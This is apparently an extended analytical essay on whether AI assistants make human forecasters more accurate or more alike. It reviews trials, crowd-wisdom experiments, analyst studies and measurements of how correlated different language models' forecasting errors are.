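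### Where the gain came from

If the assistants had helped only by giving good advice, the biased one should have helped much less. The researchers suggest that the conversation itself may have made people think harder. A simpler possibility is that many participants didn't know roughly how large the numbers were, and either assistant could give them a rough idea.

The flights question illustrates this. The biased assistant's answer was 46% too high, yet its users' average error was only 0.03. If their answers were close to the assistant's, one unit on the error scale was about fifteen times the true number of flights. Some people in the control group must have been off by enormous amounts, which made an error of about half the true number look small.

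This limits how far the result applies to ordinary forecasting questions, such as whether a government will fall by June. These ask for a probability, which can't be wrong by a factor of a thousand, and most people already know that it lies between 0 and 100%. An assistant can still supply facts and base rates for such questions, but it can't produce a 24% improvement by correcting the units.

The trial also had no group that worked without AI. The researchers gave the control group a weak model so that everyone would spend time on a similar task, and they argue that it offered little more than free chatbots did. This was a reasonable way to isolate the effect of forecasting help, but it can't rule out that people would have done better with no assistant. The researchers acknowledge this possibility but think it unlikely.

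A larger problem is that there were only six questions. With 991 participants, the study can estimate precisely how similar people would do on these six questions, but much less precisely how they would do on six others. One question was enough to reverse the ranking of the two assistants.

The researchers had planned to trim extreme errors only in the control group, but they trimmed them in all three groups after finding that outliers could make the averages differ by up to a thousandfold. The first version of *AI-Augmented Predictions*, from February 2024, reported individual errors of 0.82, 0.63 and 0.60, somewhat lower than the figures in the later text. The main finding survived the revision. In the first version, the superforecasting assistant also seemed to help more on hard questions when the Bitcoin question was excluded, but this was no longer statistically significant in the later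 analysis. That result was always fragile, because excluding Bitcoin left the migrants question as the only hard one.

*AI-Augmented Predictions* used GPT-4, which was out of date by the time the paper appeared in a journal in 2025. GPT-4 was not a strong forecaster even in 2023. In an earlier tournament, it did worse than the human crowd and did not reliably beat answering 50% to every question. People who consult today's best systems get much better advice.

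### Students with a chatbot or a search engine

A smaller experiment from the same autumn has a cleaner design and lets us calculate the spread of forecasts. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (*Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, 2024) asked people at the University of Auckland, mostly students, to predict the results of a finished but unpublished study. That study had tested how 7,665 people in 23 countries judged men and women who showed anger at work. Participants predicted 24 effects, such as how much anger changed men's ratings of a woman's competence.

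All participants spent up to 25 minutes recording unaided forecasts, then had another 25 minutes to revise them. During the revision, 116 participants chosen at random could use a GPT-4 chatbot, while the other 107 could search the web but not use AI.

With the chatbot, the median person's squared error fell from 0.27 to 0.23, a statistically significant improvement. With web search it fell from 0.30 to 0.28, which could be chance. Lippert and colleagues compared the two improvements directly and found no significant difference (p = 0.11), so the chatbot may or may not have helped more than web search.

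The researchers used squared errors and averaged people's forecasts to get the crowd's forecast, so the crowd's error equals the average person's error minus the spread of the forecasts. Subtracting their published figures gives the last column.

| | Average individual error | Crowd error | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot group, before | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Chatbot group, after | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.27 |
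| Web search group, before | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| Web search group, after | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.35 |

The chatbot users became slightly more alike and considerably more accurate, and their crowd forecast improved. The spread of forecasts fell by 0.02 in their group and by 0.05 among the web searchers, so there is no sign that the chatbot made forecasts more alike than a search engine did, but I would not rely on the difference between 0.02 and 0.05.

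The published figures are rounded, and a few people with huge errors account for much of the spread in both groups.

The crowd's forecasts were also strongly correlated with the true results before anyone consulted anything (0.92 in the chatbot group), and the correlation did not change afterwards. The group already knew which effects would be larger, so the fall in its squared error must have come from better estimates of how large the effects were in general. As in the assistant trial, help with magnitude seems to have mattered more than insight into particular questions.

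The students might have been even more accurate if they had copied GPT-4's answers. When GPT-4 answered the 24 questions directly, 50 times over, its median error was 0.09, about the same as that of 119 specialist researchers and far below the 0.23 of students who had used it. The average of its 50 answers had an error of 0.03, against 0.08 for the students' crowd. The spread of its answers was only 0.08, so students who copied them would also have been much more alike. The students' answers kept most of their variety because the students kept most of their own opinions, including inaccurate ones.

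All 24 effects came from one research project, so they are closer to one hard question with many parts than to 24 separate questions. The researchers who wrote GPT-4's instructions already knew the results, though they tried to limit their influence by settling on one set of instructions.

### An AI that made errors less alike

The most careful measurements of shared error come from medicine. In *Tool and Trainer?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) report two randomised experiments in a Chinese teaching hospital, where 576 medical novices learned to diagnose lung cancer from scans. The AI was a specialised image system, not a language model, and the task was diagnosis rather than forecasting. But the researchers measured whether people with AI help make the same mistakes as one another, which the forecasting trials did not measure.

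In the first experiment, novices without AI diagnosed 68% of scans correctly, and those who had it while working diagnosed 76%. For each mistake, the researchers counted how many others in the same group of 84 had misjudged the same scan. The average was 47 without AI and 26 with it. Some of that drop is expected, because people who make fewer mistakes have fewer to share. If errors had fallen on scans at random, the averages would have been about 27 and 20, so the excess over chance fell from about 20 people to about 5.

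The researchers then simulated three-person panels that decided by majority vote. Without AI, the panels were 70.5% accurate, about 5 percentage points lower than if their members' errors had been independent. With AI during the task, they were 82.6% accurate, and the shortfall was about 2 points. The assistance made individuals more accurate and also increased the benefit of combining their judgments.

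A plausible reason is that the novices already shared misconceptions. Nearly everyone misread certain scans, and the AI corrected many of those errors without replacing them with its own. Its users disagreed with it on about two thirds of the cases it got wrong, but on fewer than a quarter of those it got right. Forecasters who follow the same news may also share misconceptions, and an assistant could help them in the same way, provided they can spot its mistakes as well as the novices did.

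Two other results are less encouraging. Novices who had AI only during training became more accurate than the control group, but their panels fell further short of the accuracy that independent errors would have allowed (6.4 points against 5.1). Those who had AI only during the task caught about 71% of cancers, compared with 79% without it. Their overall accuracy still improved because they raised far fewer false alarms, but as a group they now leaned toward calling scans harmless, a bias that averaging their judgements in a panel would not remove.

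In the second experiment, novices used the AI for 15 cases and then worked on 15 more without it. They diagnosed 88% of the unaided cases correctly, compared with 78% for people who had never had the AI, and shared errors again hurt their panels less.

### Professionals and newer models

Working forecasters, unlike volunteers in an experiment, may not have time to read what an assistant tells them. In a non-randomised study, *Generative AI for Analysts*, Xue, Zhang and Zhu (2025) examined stock analysts before and after December 2023, when the data company FactSet added an AI assistant to its platform. They compared changes in reports that cited FactSet with changes in reports that relied on other data providers, using about 47,000 observations from 2022 to 2024.

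After the change, reports citing FactSet drew on 26% more sources and covered more topics, but their earnings forecasts became less accurate relative to those of other analysts. The decline was concentrated among analysts with heavy workloads, such as those who revised forecasts for several companies on the same day. A statistical model given the same information did not become less accurate, which suggests that the information was sound and that the analysts lacked the time to process it. Xue and colleagues could not see who used the assistant, and analysts who chose FactSet may have differed from the others in other ways. Still, the result suggests that gains among paid volunteers may not carry over to busy offices.

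No published randomised trial appears to have measured how a current language model affects the spread of people's forecasts. In their 2026 review, Xu and colleagues discuss only two studies of people forecasting with a language model's help. One is the 2023 assistant trial. The other is *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026), a small pilot in which teams, some using newer models, answered live prediction-market questions.

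The older trials could mislead in either direction. An assistant much stronger than the ones they tested should improve accuracy more for anyone who follows its advice, and it is less likely to make a crowd's forecast worse. But it also gives people better reason to copy it, which the Auckland students mostly did not do. A trial that could separate these effects would need many yes/no questions, a group with no AI, and a record of each person's forecast before and after seeing the advice. The researchers would also have to publish the variance of the forecasts alongside their accuracy. None of this would be difficult or especially expensive.

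## Whether shared information makes forecasters converge

Without a trial that directly measures the spread of AI-assisted forecasts, the closest experiments are those on how people influence one another. They measure how much people change their answers after seeing someone else's, and how this affects the group.

### Seeing other people's numbers

*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment with 144 students in Zurich, who worked in a computer laboratory in groups of twelve. Each group answered six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006, and every student gave five successive estimates for each question. Between estimates, students saw no information about the others' answers on two questions, the group's average from the previous round on two, and everyone's estimates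 on the other two. They earned money only for being close to the truth, so agreement itself earned them nothing.

Many students got the order of magnitude wrong. The true number of murders was 198, but a few huge guesses raised the mean of the first estimates to 838. The researchers averaged the logarithms of the estimates instead, so that a guess ten times too high and one ten times too low would cancel out. This method gave a crowd estimate of 174.

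When students could see other people's estimates, their own became much more similar, but the crowd's error hardly changed. The students also became more confident. The true value's rank among the twelve estimates moved about one place further from the middle, so the range of opinion would have been a misleading guide to the group's uncertainty.

The paper's title overstates its results. By the identity for squared errors, if the spread falls and the crowd's error stays the same, the average person must have become more accurate. Becker (2018), in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, makes this point and notes that a later analysis of the same data confirmed it. The crowd was no less accurate than before, but its advantage over its members shrank.

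The crowd's error fell slightly, mostly when students saw the group's average. Lorenz and colleagues attribute this to a quirk of the design. Most students' estimates were too low, but the average they saw was usually far too high, as with the 838 murders, so seeing it pulled their estimates up toward the truth.

### One central source or many equal ones

Becker also reports a larger experiment, run with Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola, in which 1,360 people recruited online estimated quantities from pictures, such as the number of candies in a jar or the percentage of people in a crowd wearing hats. Everyone gave one estimate and then revised it twice. Some people revised alone. The rest were in networks of 40, where each person saw the average estimate of their connections. Everyone in the decentralised networks had the same number of connections, while in the centralised ones one person,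 chosen at random, had far more than anyone else.

In the decentralised networks, the standard deviation of the estimates fell by 43%, so the variance fell by roughly two thirds. The average individual error fell by 23%, and the error of the crowd's mean fell by 10%. People who revised alone barely changed their answers, and their crowd did not become more accurate.

The group's average improved because people whose first estimates were good tended to revise them less. If everyone had moved the same fraction of the way toward the average, it would have stayed the same. Suppose the truth is 100 and three people guess 100, 60 and 50, for an average of 70. If the first person keeps their estimate and the other two move halfway to 70, the estimates become 100, 65 and 60. They are now closer together, and their average, 75, is closer to the truth. In Becker's data, the crowd's mean improved most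 on the tasks where accurate people revised their estimates least.

In the centralised networks, people's estimates became just as similar, with a 42% fall in the standard deviation, but on average the crowd's accuracy did not reliably improve. The error of the group's mean fell by 43% when the central person's first estimate was on the same side of the mean as the truth, and rose by 19% when it was on the other side.

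Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, calls centralisation the key network property for the accuracy of crowds. But Almaatouq (2020), in *When social influence promotes the wisdom of crowds*, reanalysed four experiments with 4,002 participants and concluded that a network's shape alone does not determine how accurate the crowd is. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) uses a simulation to argue that the effect of social influence depends on how accurate and how varied the group is initially.

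A shared AI assistant most resembles the centralised network, since everyone hears from the same source, though it is a more extreme case. The central person in Becker's experiment saw the average of other people's estimates and could change her mind, but a language model normally doesn't carry information from one user's forecast to the next user. Each central person also influenced only one network, whereas a popular model can influence thousands of groups at once, so its mistakes don't average out between organisations.

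The central people in Becker's networks, however, were chosen at random and were no better than anyone else on average. People choose an AI assistant because they expect it to be good. If its forecasts are more accurate than the crowd's, its central position helps the group. And if forecasters who know more than the assistant about a question stick to their own forecasts, as the accurate people did in the decentralised networks, the group may keep much of what they know.

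### What forecasting teams gained by sharing

The people in these experiments saw only numbers. Members of forecasting teams can also exchange facts and arguments, which is closer to a conversation with an assistant. The best evidence on such teams comes from the Good Judgment Project, which entered a forecasting tournament that IARPA sponsored from 2011 to 2015. The project's organisers randomly assigned thousands of volunteers to work alone or in online teams, with or without training in probability. The volunteers forecast world events, such as whether Serbia would become a candidate for European Union membership by the end of 2011.

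Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, compared forecasts made 30 days before each question closed. Untrained forecasters had an average Brier score of 0.22 when working alone and 0.18 in teams. Trained forecasters averaged 0.19 alone and 0.14 in teams. These are scores for individual forecasters, so they show that sharing helped team members but don't measure the accuracy of the combined forecast.

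The paper explains such gains with the bias-information-noise model. In this model, all the evidence about an event, including evidence nobody has yet, adds up to a single hidden number, and the event happens if this number is positive. Each forecaster forms an impression of the number and turns it into a probability. Bias is the difference between the average impression and the average true value. Information is the covariance between impressions and true values, or how far the two rise and fall together. Noise is the variance of the impressions minus that covariance.

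In a coin game from the paper, someone tosses a fair coin twice, and forecasters give the probability that both tosses came up heads. A forecaster who has seen neither toss should answer 25%. One who has seen only the first toss should answer 50% after heads and 0% after tails, and this variation is information. Another forecaster sees an unrelated toss, mistakes it for the first, and also answers 50% or 0%, each half the time. This variation is noise, but nobody could tell the two sets of forecasts apart without knowing the outcomes.

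The same game shows when convergence matters. The table gives the expected scores for a very large crowd that averages its forecasts.

| What the forecasters have seen | Average individual Brier score | Average spread | Crowd's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different unrelated toss each | 0.250 | 0.063 | 0.188 |
| Nothing | 0.188 | 0 | 0.188 |
| Half the first toss, half the second | 0.125 | 0.031 | 0.094 |
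| All the first toss only | 0.125 | 0 | 0.125 |
| All both tosses | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If an assistant persuades people to ignore the unrelated tosses, their forecasts no longer differ, each person becomes more accurate, and the crowd is no less accurate. In another case, half the people know the first toss, half know the second, and an assistant leads everyone to rely on the first alone. Each person's average score stays the same, so nobody notices a problem, but the crowd's error rises by a third. If people instead tell each other what they have seen, they also agree completely, but every forecast is perfect.

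The real teams' gains came from lower noise, lower bias and more information. Because these effects interact, the researchers averaged each one's contribution over every possible order of making the changes. For untrained forecasters, lower noise contributed a gain equal to 8.3% of the Brier score of people working alone, lower bias 3.7% and more information 2.0%. The table converts these figures, and those for trained forecasters, into shares of the total gain in the model.

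| Source of the teams' gain | Untrained forecasters | Trained forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Less noise | 59% | 45% |
| Less bias | 26% | 34% |
| More information | 14% | 21% |

The paper also describes how much a perfect method could gain by removing all noise and bias and supplying all missing information. It splits that gain into 50% for noise and 25% each for bias and information, which is easy to mistake for the teams' result.

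Since about half the gain came from reducing noise, some loss of variety among team members was probably harmless or useful. The paper doesn't report the spread of forecasts on individual questions, so readers can't tell from it how much they converged. Satopää and colleagues count overconfidence as noise, although it is a consistent fault, so part of the "noise" that teams removed may have been a shared habit of giving extreme probabilities.

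In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää and colleagues found that simple averaging also works almost entirely by reducing noise. Five analysts might therefore gain noticeably from an assistant that only reduced the noise in their forecasts, but a crowd of several hundred would gain very little unless the assistant also reduced bias or added information.

The comparison with AI has limits. The organisers warned teams about groupthink and told them to take opposing arguments seriously. Members could also see one another's forecasts, which may have discouraged careless answers. More importantly, each member could bring different knowledge to the team. An assistant can give everyone a fact that none of them had, but it can pass one analyst's private information to another only if someone has given it that information and permission to share it.

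### Metaculus before and after ChatGPT

If assistants make forecasters more alike, the effect might show up on public forecasting sites. Spiro looked for it on Metaculus, using 179 questions open both before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. For each question, Spiro took the site's last combined forecast before November 1, 2022, and its first after February 1, 2023, then asked three language models for their forecasts.

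The site's forecasts did tend to move toward the models' (a correlation of 0.20). That alone reveals little, because news that arrives over the winter moves people toward the right answer, and a good model's forecast also lies in that direction. Two people walking to the same station aren't necessarily following each other. Spiro therefore used a regression, which estimates the separate contribution of each factor:

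change in the site's forecast = −0.015 + 0.061 × (outcome − old forecast) + 0.023 × (AI forecast − old forecast)

Suppose the site's forecast was 40%, the AI's was 70%, and the event later happened. The second term, which represents movement toward the truth, raises the site's forecast by about 3.7 percentage points. The third, which represents any additional movement toward the AI's forecast, raises it by only 0.7 points, and this effect could easily be chance (p = 0.36). The 95% confidence interval for the third term's coefficient runs from −0.027 to 0.073, so in this example the effect could range from 0.8 points away from the AI's forecast to 2.2 points toward it.

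The absence of a clear effect is weak evidence that there was none. If the true coefficient were 0.023, a study of this size would detect it only 23% of the time. Statistical error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so by the paper's figures, an 80% chance of detection would take about 1,300 questions. Spiro suggests that about 500 would be enough to detect it reliably, which seems too low.

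Timing is an even bigger problem. The second forecast usually came about two months after ChatGPT's launch and before GPT-4's release, when few people can have been regularly using a chatbot to forecast. The AI forecasts came from models that Spiro consulted in 2025, including GPT-4o, which nobody could have used in early 2023. If some Metaculus users had copied ChatGPT's answers that winter, the regression would not have detected it wherever those answers differed from the later models'. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled, and a minority of copiers can barely move the site's median.

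Spiro also reports no change in variance (p = 0.94), but that test compared the site's combined forecasts across different questions. For a crowd, the spread that matters is between individual forecasts on the same question. If a hundred people gave forecasts from 10% to 90% on one question, with a median of 50%, and an assistant then moved them all to 50%, their disagreement would vanish but the median would stay the same, so the test would show no change.

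### Did human biases come to resemble the AI's?

In a further study, Spiro compared patterns of bias in five subjects. For each subject, Spiro subtracted the outcomes from the forecasts and averaged the differences, so a positive figure means that forecasters expected too many events to happen. If people were picking up the models' biases, their own biases should have become more like the models' after ChatGPT appeared.

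| Subject | Questions before / after ChatGPT | AI bias | Human bias before | Human bias after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 20 / 11 | +0.08 | 0.00 | +0.02 |
| Geopolitics | 90 / 19 | +0.07 | +0.07 | −0.07 |
| Health | 34 / 6 | +0.12 | −0.02 | +0.17 |
| Society | 31 / 15 | +0.17 | +0.13 | +0.03 |
| Technology | 16 / 8 | +0.25 | +0.25 | −0.08 |

The correlation between the AI and human columns fell from 0.87 before ChatGPT to −0.28 afterwards, the opposite of what copying would produce. Spiro suggests that forecasters who knew the technology well may have learned to correct for AI's overconfidence about it. But each correlation is calculated from only five points, and Spiro's test shows that a change this large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.92).

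The individual figures are also sensitive to single outcomes. Only six health questions date from after ChatGPT, and if one more of those six events had happened, the human bias on health would have dropped from +0.17 to almost zero. The early resemblance between human and AI biases may also come partly from shared outcomes. Spiro lists one AI bias per subject, and about three quarters of the questions come from before ChatGPT. If the AI figures cover both periods, they share most of their outcomes with the earlier human figures, and a run of surprising outcomes would push both in the same direction. The high early correlation is therefore not strong evidence that the models learned their biases from people, nor is the later drop strong evidence that people resisted them.

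### Stock analysts and traders

Stock analysts are better suited to this question in some respects, since they publish many forecasts of the same numbers and many of them pay for the same tools. Shared sources seem to make their forecasts more alike. Analysts whose firms subscribe to similar data feeds tend to issue similar forecasts at similar times, and consensus forecasts that draw on a wider mix of data providers tend to be more accurate.

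An AI assistant could strengthen this effect by drawing more analysts to one provider. Xue and colleagues found that the share of analysts' reports citing FactSet rose from about 25% to nearly 50% after the company added its assistant. They did not measure whether the forecasts moved closer together. The newer reports contained a more conflicting mix of good and bad signs about each company, which could leave analysts more room to disagree. The study's measure of accuracy compares analysts with one another, so it would not change if an assistant led every analyst to overestimate a company's earnings by the same amount, even though the consensus would be worse.

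Other research on analysts is more favourable to AI. Kimbrough, Subasi and Yang, in *AI-powered Analysts*, found that analysts at brokerages that had integrated AI more fully made more accurate earnings forecasts, apparently because AI reduced the effects of fatigue and excessive optimism. Many analysts are too optimistic, so if AI corrects this bias, their forecasts can all move in the same direction and the consensus will improve. *Too Much of a Good Thing* reports that moderate use of AI improved analysts' accuracy but heavy reliance weakened the gain, and that less skilled analysts benefited while highly skilled ones showed no clear benefit. If weaker analysts are catching up with stronger ones, some convergence would reflect better forecasting.

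Other evidence suggests that AI can make forecasters diverge. Brokerages that invest more in AI tend to have analysts whose forecasts are further from the consensus, especially where private information is valuable. This is probably because automation gives analysts more time to question managers and do their own research. An assistant would then make forecasts more varied, provided people spend the saved time on research that the assistant can't do. None of these analyst studies assigned the use of AI at random.

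For traders, the closest evidence concerns AI agents acting without people. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) tested language models in versions of classic herding experiments, in which investors must weigh their own information against what others are doing. The models relied on their private information more than people do, although they could be led to follow the herd when told to maximise profit. This is reassuring about imitation, which is one cause of convergence. But an experiment can give each agent different private information, whereas agents built on the same model and reading the same news may reach the same conclusion without seeing one another's trades.

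No published study appears to have measured whether traders on prediction markets agreed more after they started using AI. Market prices can't show this, because a price, like the Metaculus median, can stay the same while the opinions behind it converge. Researchers would need individual traders' positions or, on a forecasting site, each person's forecasts over time, and a record of who used an AI assistant.

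## How alike the errors of different AI models are

If everyone on a forecasting team consults the same model, they are all exposed to its mistakes. Having analysts use different models, such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, reduces this problem only if the models make different mistakes.

### Three models that missed together

Spiro tested this with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the three older models whose scores on 568 Metaculus questions appeared earlier. Each model answered with a single number and no explanation. Spiro calculated each error by subtracting the outcome from the forecast.

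The errors of GPT-4o and Claude had a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. The average was 0.77, and removing the questions whose answers had probably leaked into the training data barely changed that average (0.78).

For three models whose errors have a correlation of 0.77, the formula for the effective number gives 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77), or 1.18. Spiro gives 1.3 for three models, but that is the limit as the number of equally correlated models grows (1/0.77, or 1.30). Spiro concludes that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise".

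All three models also overestimated the probability of events, by an average of 12 percentage points for GPT-4o, 7 for Claude and 14 for Gemini. The correlation between their errors doesn't reflect this shared bias, because calculating it subtracts each model's average error. A team that divided its questions among the three models would still get forecasts that were too high on average.

Yet the models' forecasts typically differed by 25 to 30 percentage points (as a root mean square). We can calculate this gap from Spiro's published scores, leans and correlations because subtracting one model's error from another's cancels the outcome and leaves only the difference between their forecasts. By the identity for squared errors, averaging the three forecasts would have given a Brier score of about 0.150, better than the models' average of 0.175 and the best model's 0.161.

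### What a raw error correlation contains

How can forecasts that differ by 25 points have errors that correlate at 0.8? Call the best probability that anyone could have given for an event q. Then each forecaster's error has two parts:

forecast − outcome = (forecast − q) − (outcome − q)

The first bracket is the forecaster's own mistake. The second is the surprise, the part of the outcome that nobody could have foreseen. The surprise is the same for everyone who answers the question, which is why errors were so highly correlated in the coin-toss example.

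The correlation between the models' errors can be roughly corrected for outcomes that no forecaster could have predicted. On the questions without suspected leaks, the models' errors had a variance of about 0.21, estimated from their Brier scores and average leans. At a correlation of 0.78, any two models shared about 0.164 of that variance. If the Metaculus crowd's Brier score of 0.100 on these questions came entirely from unpredictable outcomes, subtracting 0.10 from both figures leaves 0.064 out of 0.11, a correlation of about 0.58. Three models would then count as 1.4 independent forecasters, and an unlimited number as 1.7.

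This estimate could be wrong in either direction. Some of the crowd's error was surely avoidable, so subtracting all of it makes the models look less alike than they were. But Metaculus forecasters could follow the news, while the models saw only each question's title and background. Part of the remaining error comes from news that all three models lacked, which a model with web search might have found. The models probably shared many mistakes, though fewer than 0.77 suggests.

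A fair test would have people and models answer the same questions on the same day, with access to the same information. Surprise in the outcomes would then inflate the error correlations among people and among models equally. Researchers could remove this effect by measuring each forecast against a much better estimate, such as the price in a busy prediction market shortly before the outcome. They would also need to know why the people disagreed, since careless answers reduce error correlation without adding anything useful. The bias-information-noise model could help explain the disagreement, although in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* the improvements it implied differed from the observed ones by one or two percent of the original model's score.

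### The human figure of 0.1 to 0.3

Spiro compares the models' 0.77 with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters and concludes that the models' errors are three to five times as correlated. The human range is credited to a 2014 paper by Albert Mannes, Jack Soll and Richard Larrick. An early version of that research, *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (Mannes, Soll and Larrick, 2012), analysed laboratory estimates of quantities such as distances, prices and weights, and economists' forecasts of indicators such as growth and inflation. Neither kind of data consists of probabilities for yes/no events. Surprising outcomes also make forecasters' errors more correlated, an effect that is absent when people estimate a distance.

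The economists' results don't fit the range well either. If errors correlate at 0.3 and follow a bell curve, averaging across a large panel should cut the typical error roughly in half. Averaging cut it by 37% in the laboratory data and by only 21% among the economists, so the correlation between the economists' errors must have been considerably higher than 0.3.

The errors of forecasting models unrelated to chatbots can be even more alike. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention collected case forecasts from many research groups. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) found clusters of these models whose errors often correlated above 0.95. Combining 28 models could have reduced the error by 97% if their errors had been independent, but the actual reduction was 34%. Byun and Wilder's *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that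 human and AI errors are also positively correlated on forecasting and social-science benchmarks. A high error correlation among language models doesn't show that they are unusually alike unless they are compared with other forecasters on the same questions.

One study compares people and models on the same items, though the task isn't forecasting. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had already judged each item. On the main set of 1,000 items, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Across three sets of items, the effective number of independent judges was between 2.2 and 2.5 for the models and between 4.0 and 5.8 for people.

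These items have fixed answers, so unexpected events can't explain the models' similarity. Differences in difficulty between items accounted for at most about a third of the accuracy that the panel lost through shared errors. All nine models were wrong together on 51 of the 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced less than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine equally accurate but independent judges would almost never agree on a wrong answer.

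The comparison favours people, however, because Kohli defined the right answer as the one most people gave. A mistake that most people made would therefore count as correct, and a model that gave the right answer could be marked wrong. Still, the gap between 2.2 and 5.8 is large, and it is better evidence that models from different companies err alike than Spiro's comparison with a range from other tasks.

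### Which model adds most to a group

Forecasters can't measure shared errors until the outcomes are known, but they can measure how much the models' forecasts differ. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) compared the forecasts of seven models on 104 soccer matches. The models' probabilities for a home win, a draw or an away win had an average correlation of 0.943. Averaging all seven forecasts improved the Brier score by only 0.0047 over the average model.

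These correlations are between forecasts, so the match results don't inflate them. But good forecasters ought to agree that a strong team will probably beat a weak one, so a high correlation could reflect either shared knowledge or a shared mistake. The small gain from averaging is more informative because, for squared errors, it equals the spread of the forecasts. Since that spread is small, an analyst who switched from one of these models to another would usually have received nearly the same advice.

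Aitchison and colleagues looked for combinations of models that gain more. They used 113 yes/no questions from a spring 2025 Metaculus tournament for AI systems, and five models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5, and a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with extra training on forecasting questions. All five received the same research on each question, so they differed only in how they judged it. The researchers scored the forecasts on a logarithmic scale where a forecast of 50% earns 0 points and certainty in the right answer earns 100.

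Aitchison and colleagues then scored all 101 possible combinations of five forecasts per question, with no more than three from any one model. The best combination used two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok. To see how much each of these models mattered, they removed it and found the best combination without it.

| Model removed | Points lost by the best remaining group |
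|---|---|
| Grok 4 | about 1.7 |
| Specially trained gpt-oss-120b | about 0.6 |
| GPT-5 | under 0.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | under 0.1 |

Grok was the third most accurate model on its own, but it was the hardest to replace because its forecasts differed most usefully from the others'. GPT-5 and Gemini gave such similar forecasts that either could replace the other.

The paper doesn't measure how much of a group's gain comes from accuracy and how much from diversity. The results can't be split neatly into average error and spread, because that requires squared error and these are logarithmic scores of a plain average. But the best blend of GPT-5 and Gemini beat the better of the two by at most 0.6 points, and all of that gain came from diversity, since a blend can beat its best member only if its members disagree. Adding the specially trained model gained about 2.7 points, which may partly reflect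 its own accuracy. Because the five models' individual scores were within a few points of each other, Aitchison and colleagues reasonably infer that diversity explains most of the difference in what each one added.

The amounts are small. On this scale, 1.7 points is about what a forecaster gains by answering 81% instead of 80% for an event that happens. The amounts are also uncertain, because the researchers chose the best group using the same questions on which they scored it and gave no margins of error. If a model moves the group's forecast from 30% to 60% on one event that happens, it adds 0.9 points to the average over 113 questions, so two such questions would account for Grok's entire contribution. The researchers regard the ranking as robust and the amounts as indicative, but with so few questions even the ranking could change.

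### Learning whom to listen to

Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, tried to learn from data how much weight to give each model's forecasts. Fifteen models, from small ones that run on a laptop to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, gave probabilities without searching for news. The 254 questions came from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. Douven used 160 older questions to train two methods of combining the forecasts, then tested both methods on 94 questions that closed after every model's training data ended.

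| Method | Brier score on the 94 newer questions |
|---|---|
| Plain average of the 15 models | 0.313 |
| Neural network | 0.264 |
| Answering 50% every time | 0.250 |
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability) | 0.241 |

The regression's weights were almost unrelated to each model's accuracy (a rank correlation of −0.08). They tended to be higher for models whose errors correlated less with those of the others (0.48). Nine of the fifteen models received negative weights, so a higher forecast from one of them lowered the combined forecast. Douven concludes that the method works by exploiting differences between the models' errors, not merely by picking out the best models.

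That may be true, but with only fifteen models, a rank correlation of 0.48 could still be due to chance (p is about 0.07). The table suggests another reason for the improvement. The plain average did worse than answering 50% every time, so any method that learned to discount the models' forecasts would have done much better. A constant 50% would have achieved seven eighths of the regression's improvement over the average.

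A simple formula that Douven extracted from the neural network fits this explanation. It subtracts Claude Haiku's forecast from Gemini Pro's and converts the difference into a probability. It scored 0.243 on the newer questions, nearly as well as the regression. The difference between two probabilities is always between -1 and 1, so the formula can only produce forecasts between 27% and 73%, and much of its success may come from avoiding extreme forecasts. The models' disagreements did contain some information, since the regression ranked events that happened above events that didn't 63% of the time, compared with 50% for the plain average.

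Leaked answers affect these comparisons as well. The small models' average had a Brier score 36% worse than the large models' on the original 208 questions, many of which had closed before some models' training ended, but only 9% worse on the 94 newer questions. A team that chose models by their scores on old questions could therefore be favoring those trained on more of the answers.

### Letting the models read one another

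A forecaster can also show each model what the others wrote. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, tested this on 202 questions from the same Metaculus tournament. Each group had three members, either GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro or three copies of one model. The members first forecast separately, then read each other's forecasts and reasoning and could revise their own forecasts. In half the conditions every member received the same background information, and in the other half each received a different piece. The table gives the Brier scores of the groups' median forecasts.

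| Group | Before | After | p-value of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models, same information | 0.162 | 0.153 | 0.014 |
| Different models, different information | 0.153 | 0.145 | 0.26 |
| Copies, same information | 0.171 | 0.177 | 0.12 |
| Copies, different information | 0.169 | 0.170 | 0.90 |

Exchange helped the mixed groups a little and didn't help the copies. Only the improvement in the mixed groups is statistically significant, and it would narrowly fail a strict correction for four tests. The evidence for a difference between mixed groups and copies is stronger when all members had the same information. The two changes then differ by about 0.016, nearly three times the margin that chance would usually produce.

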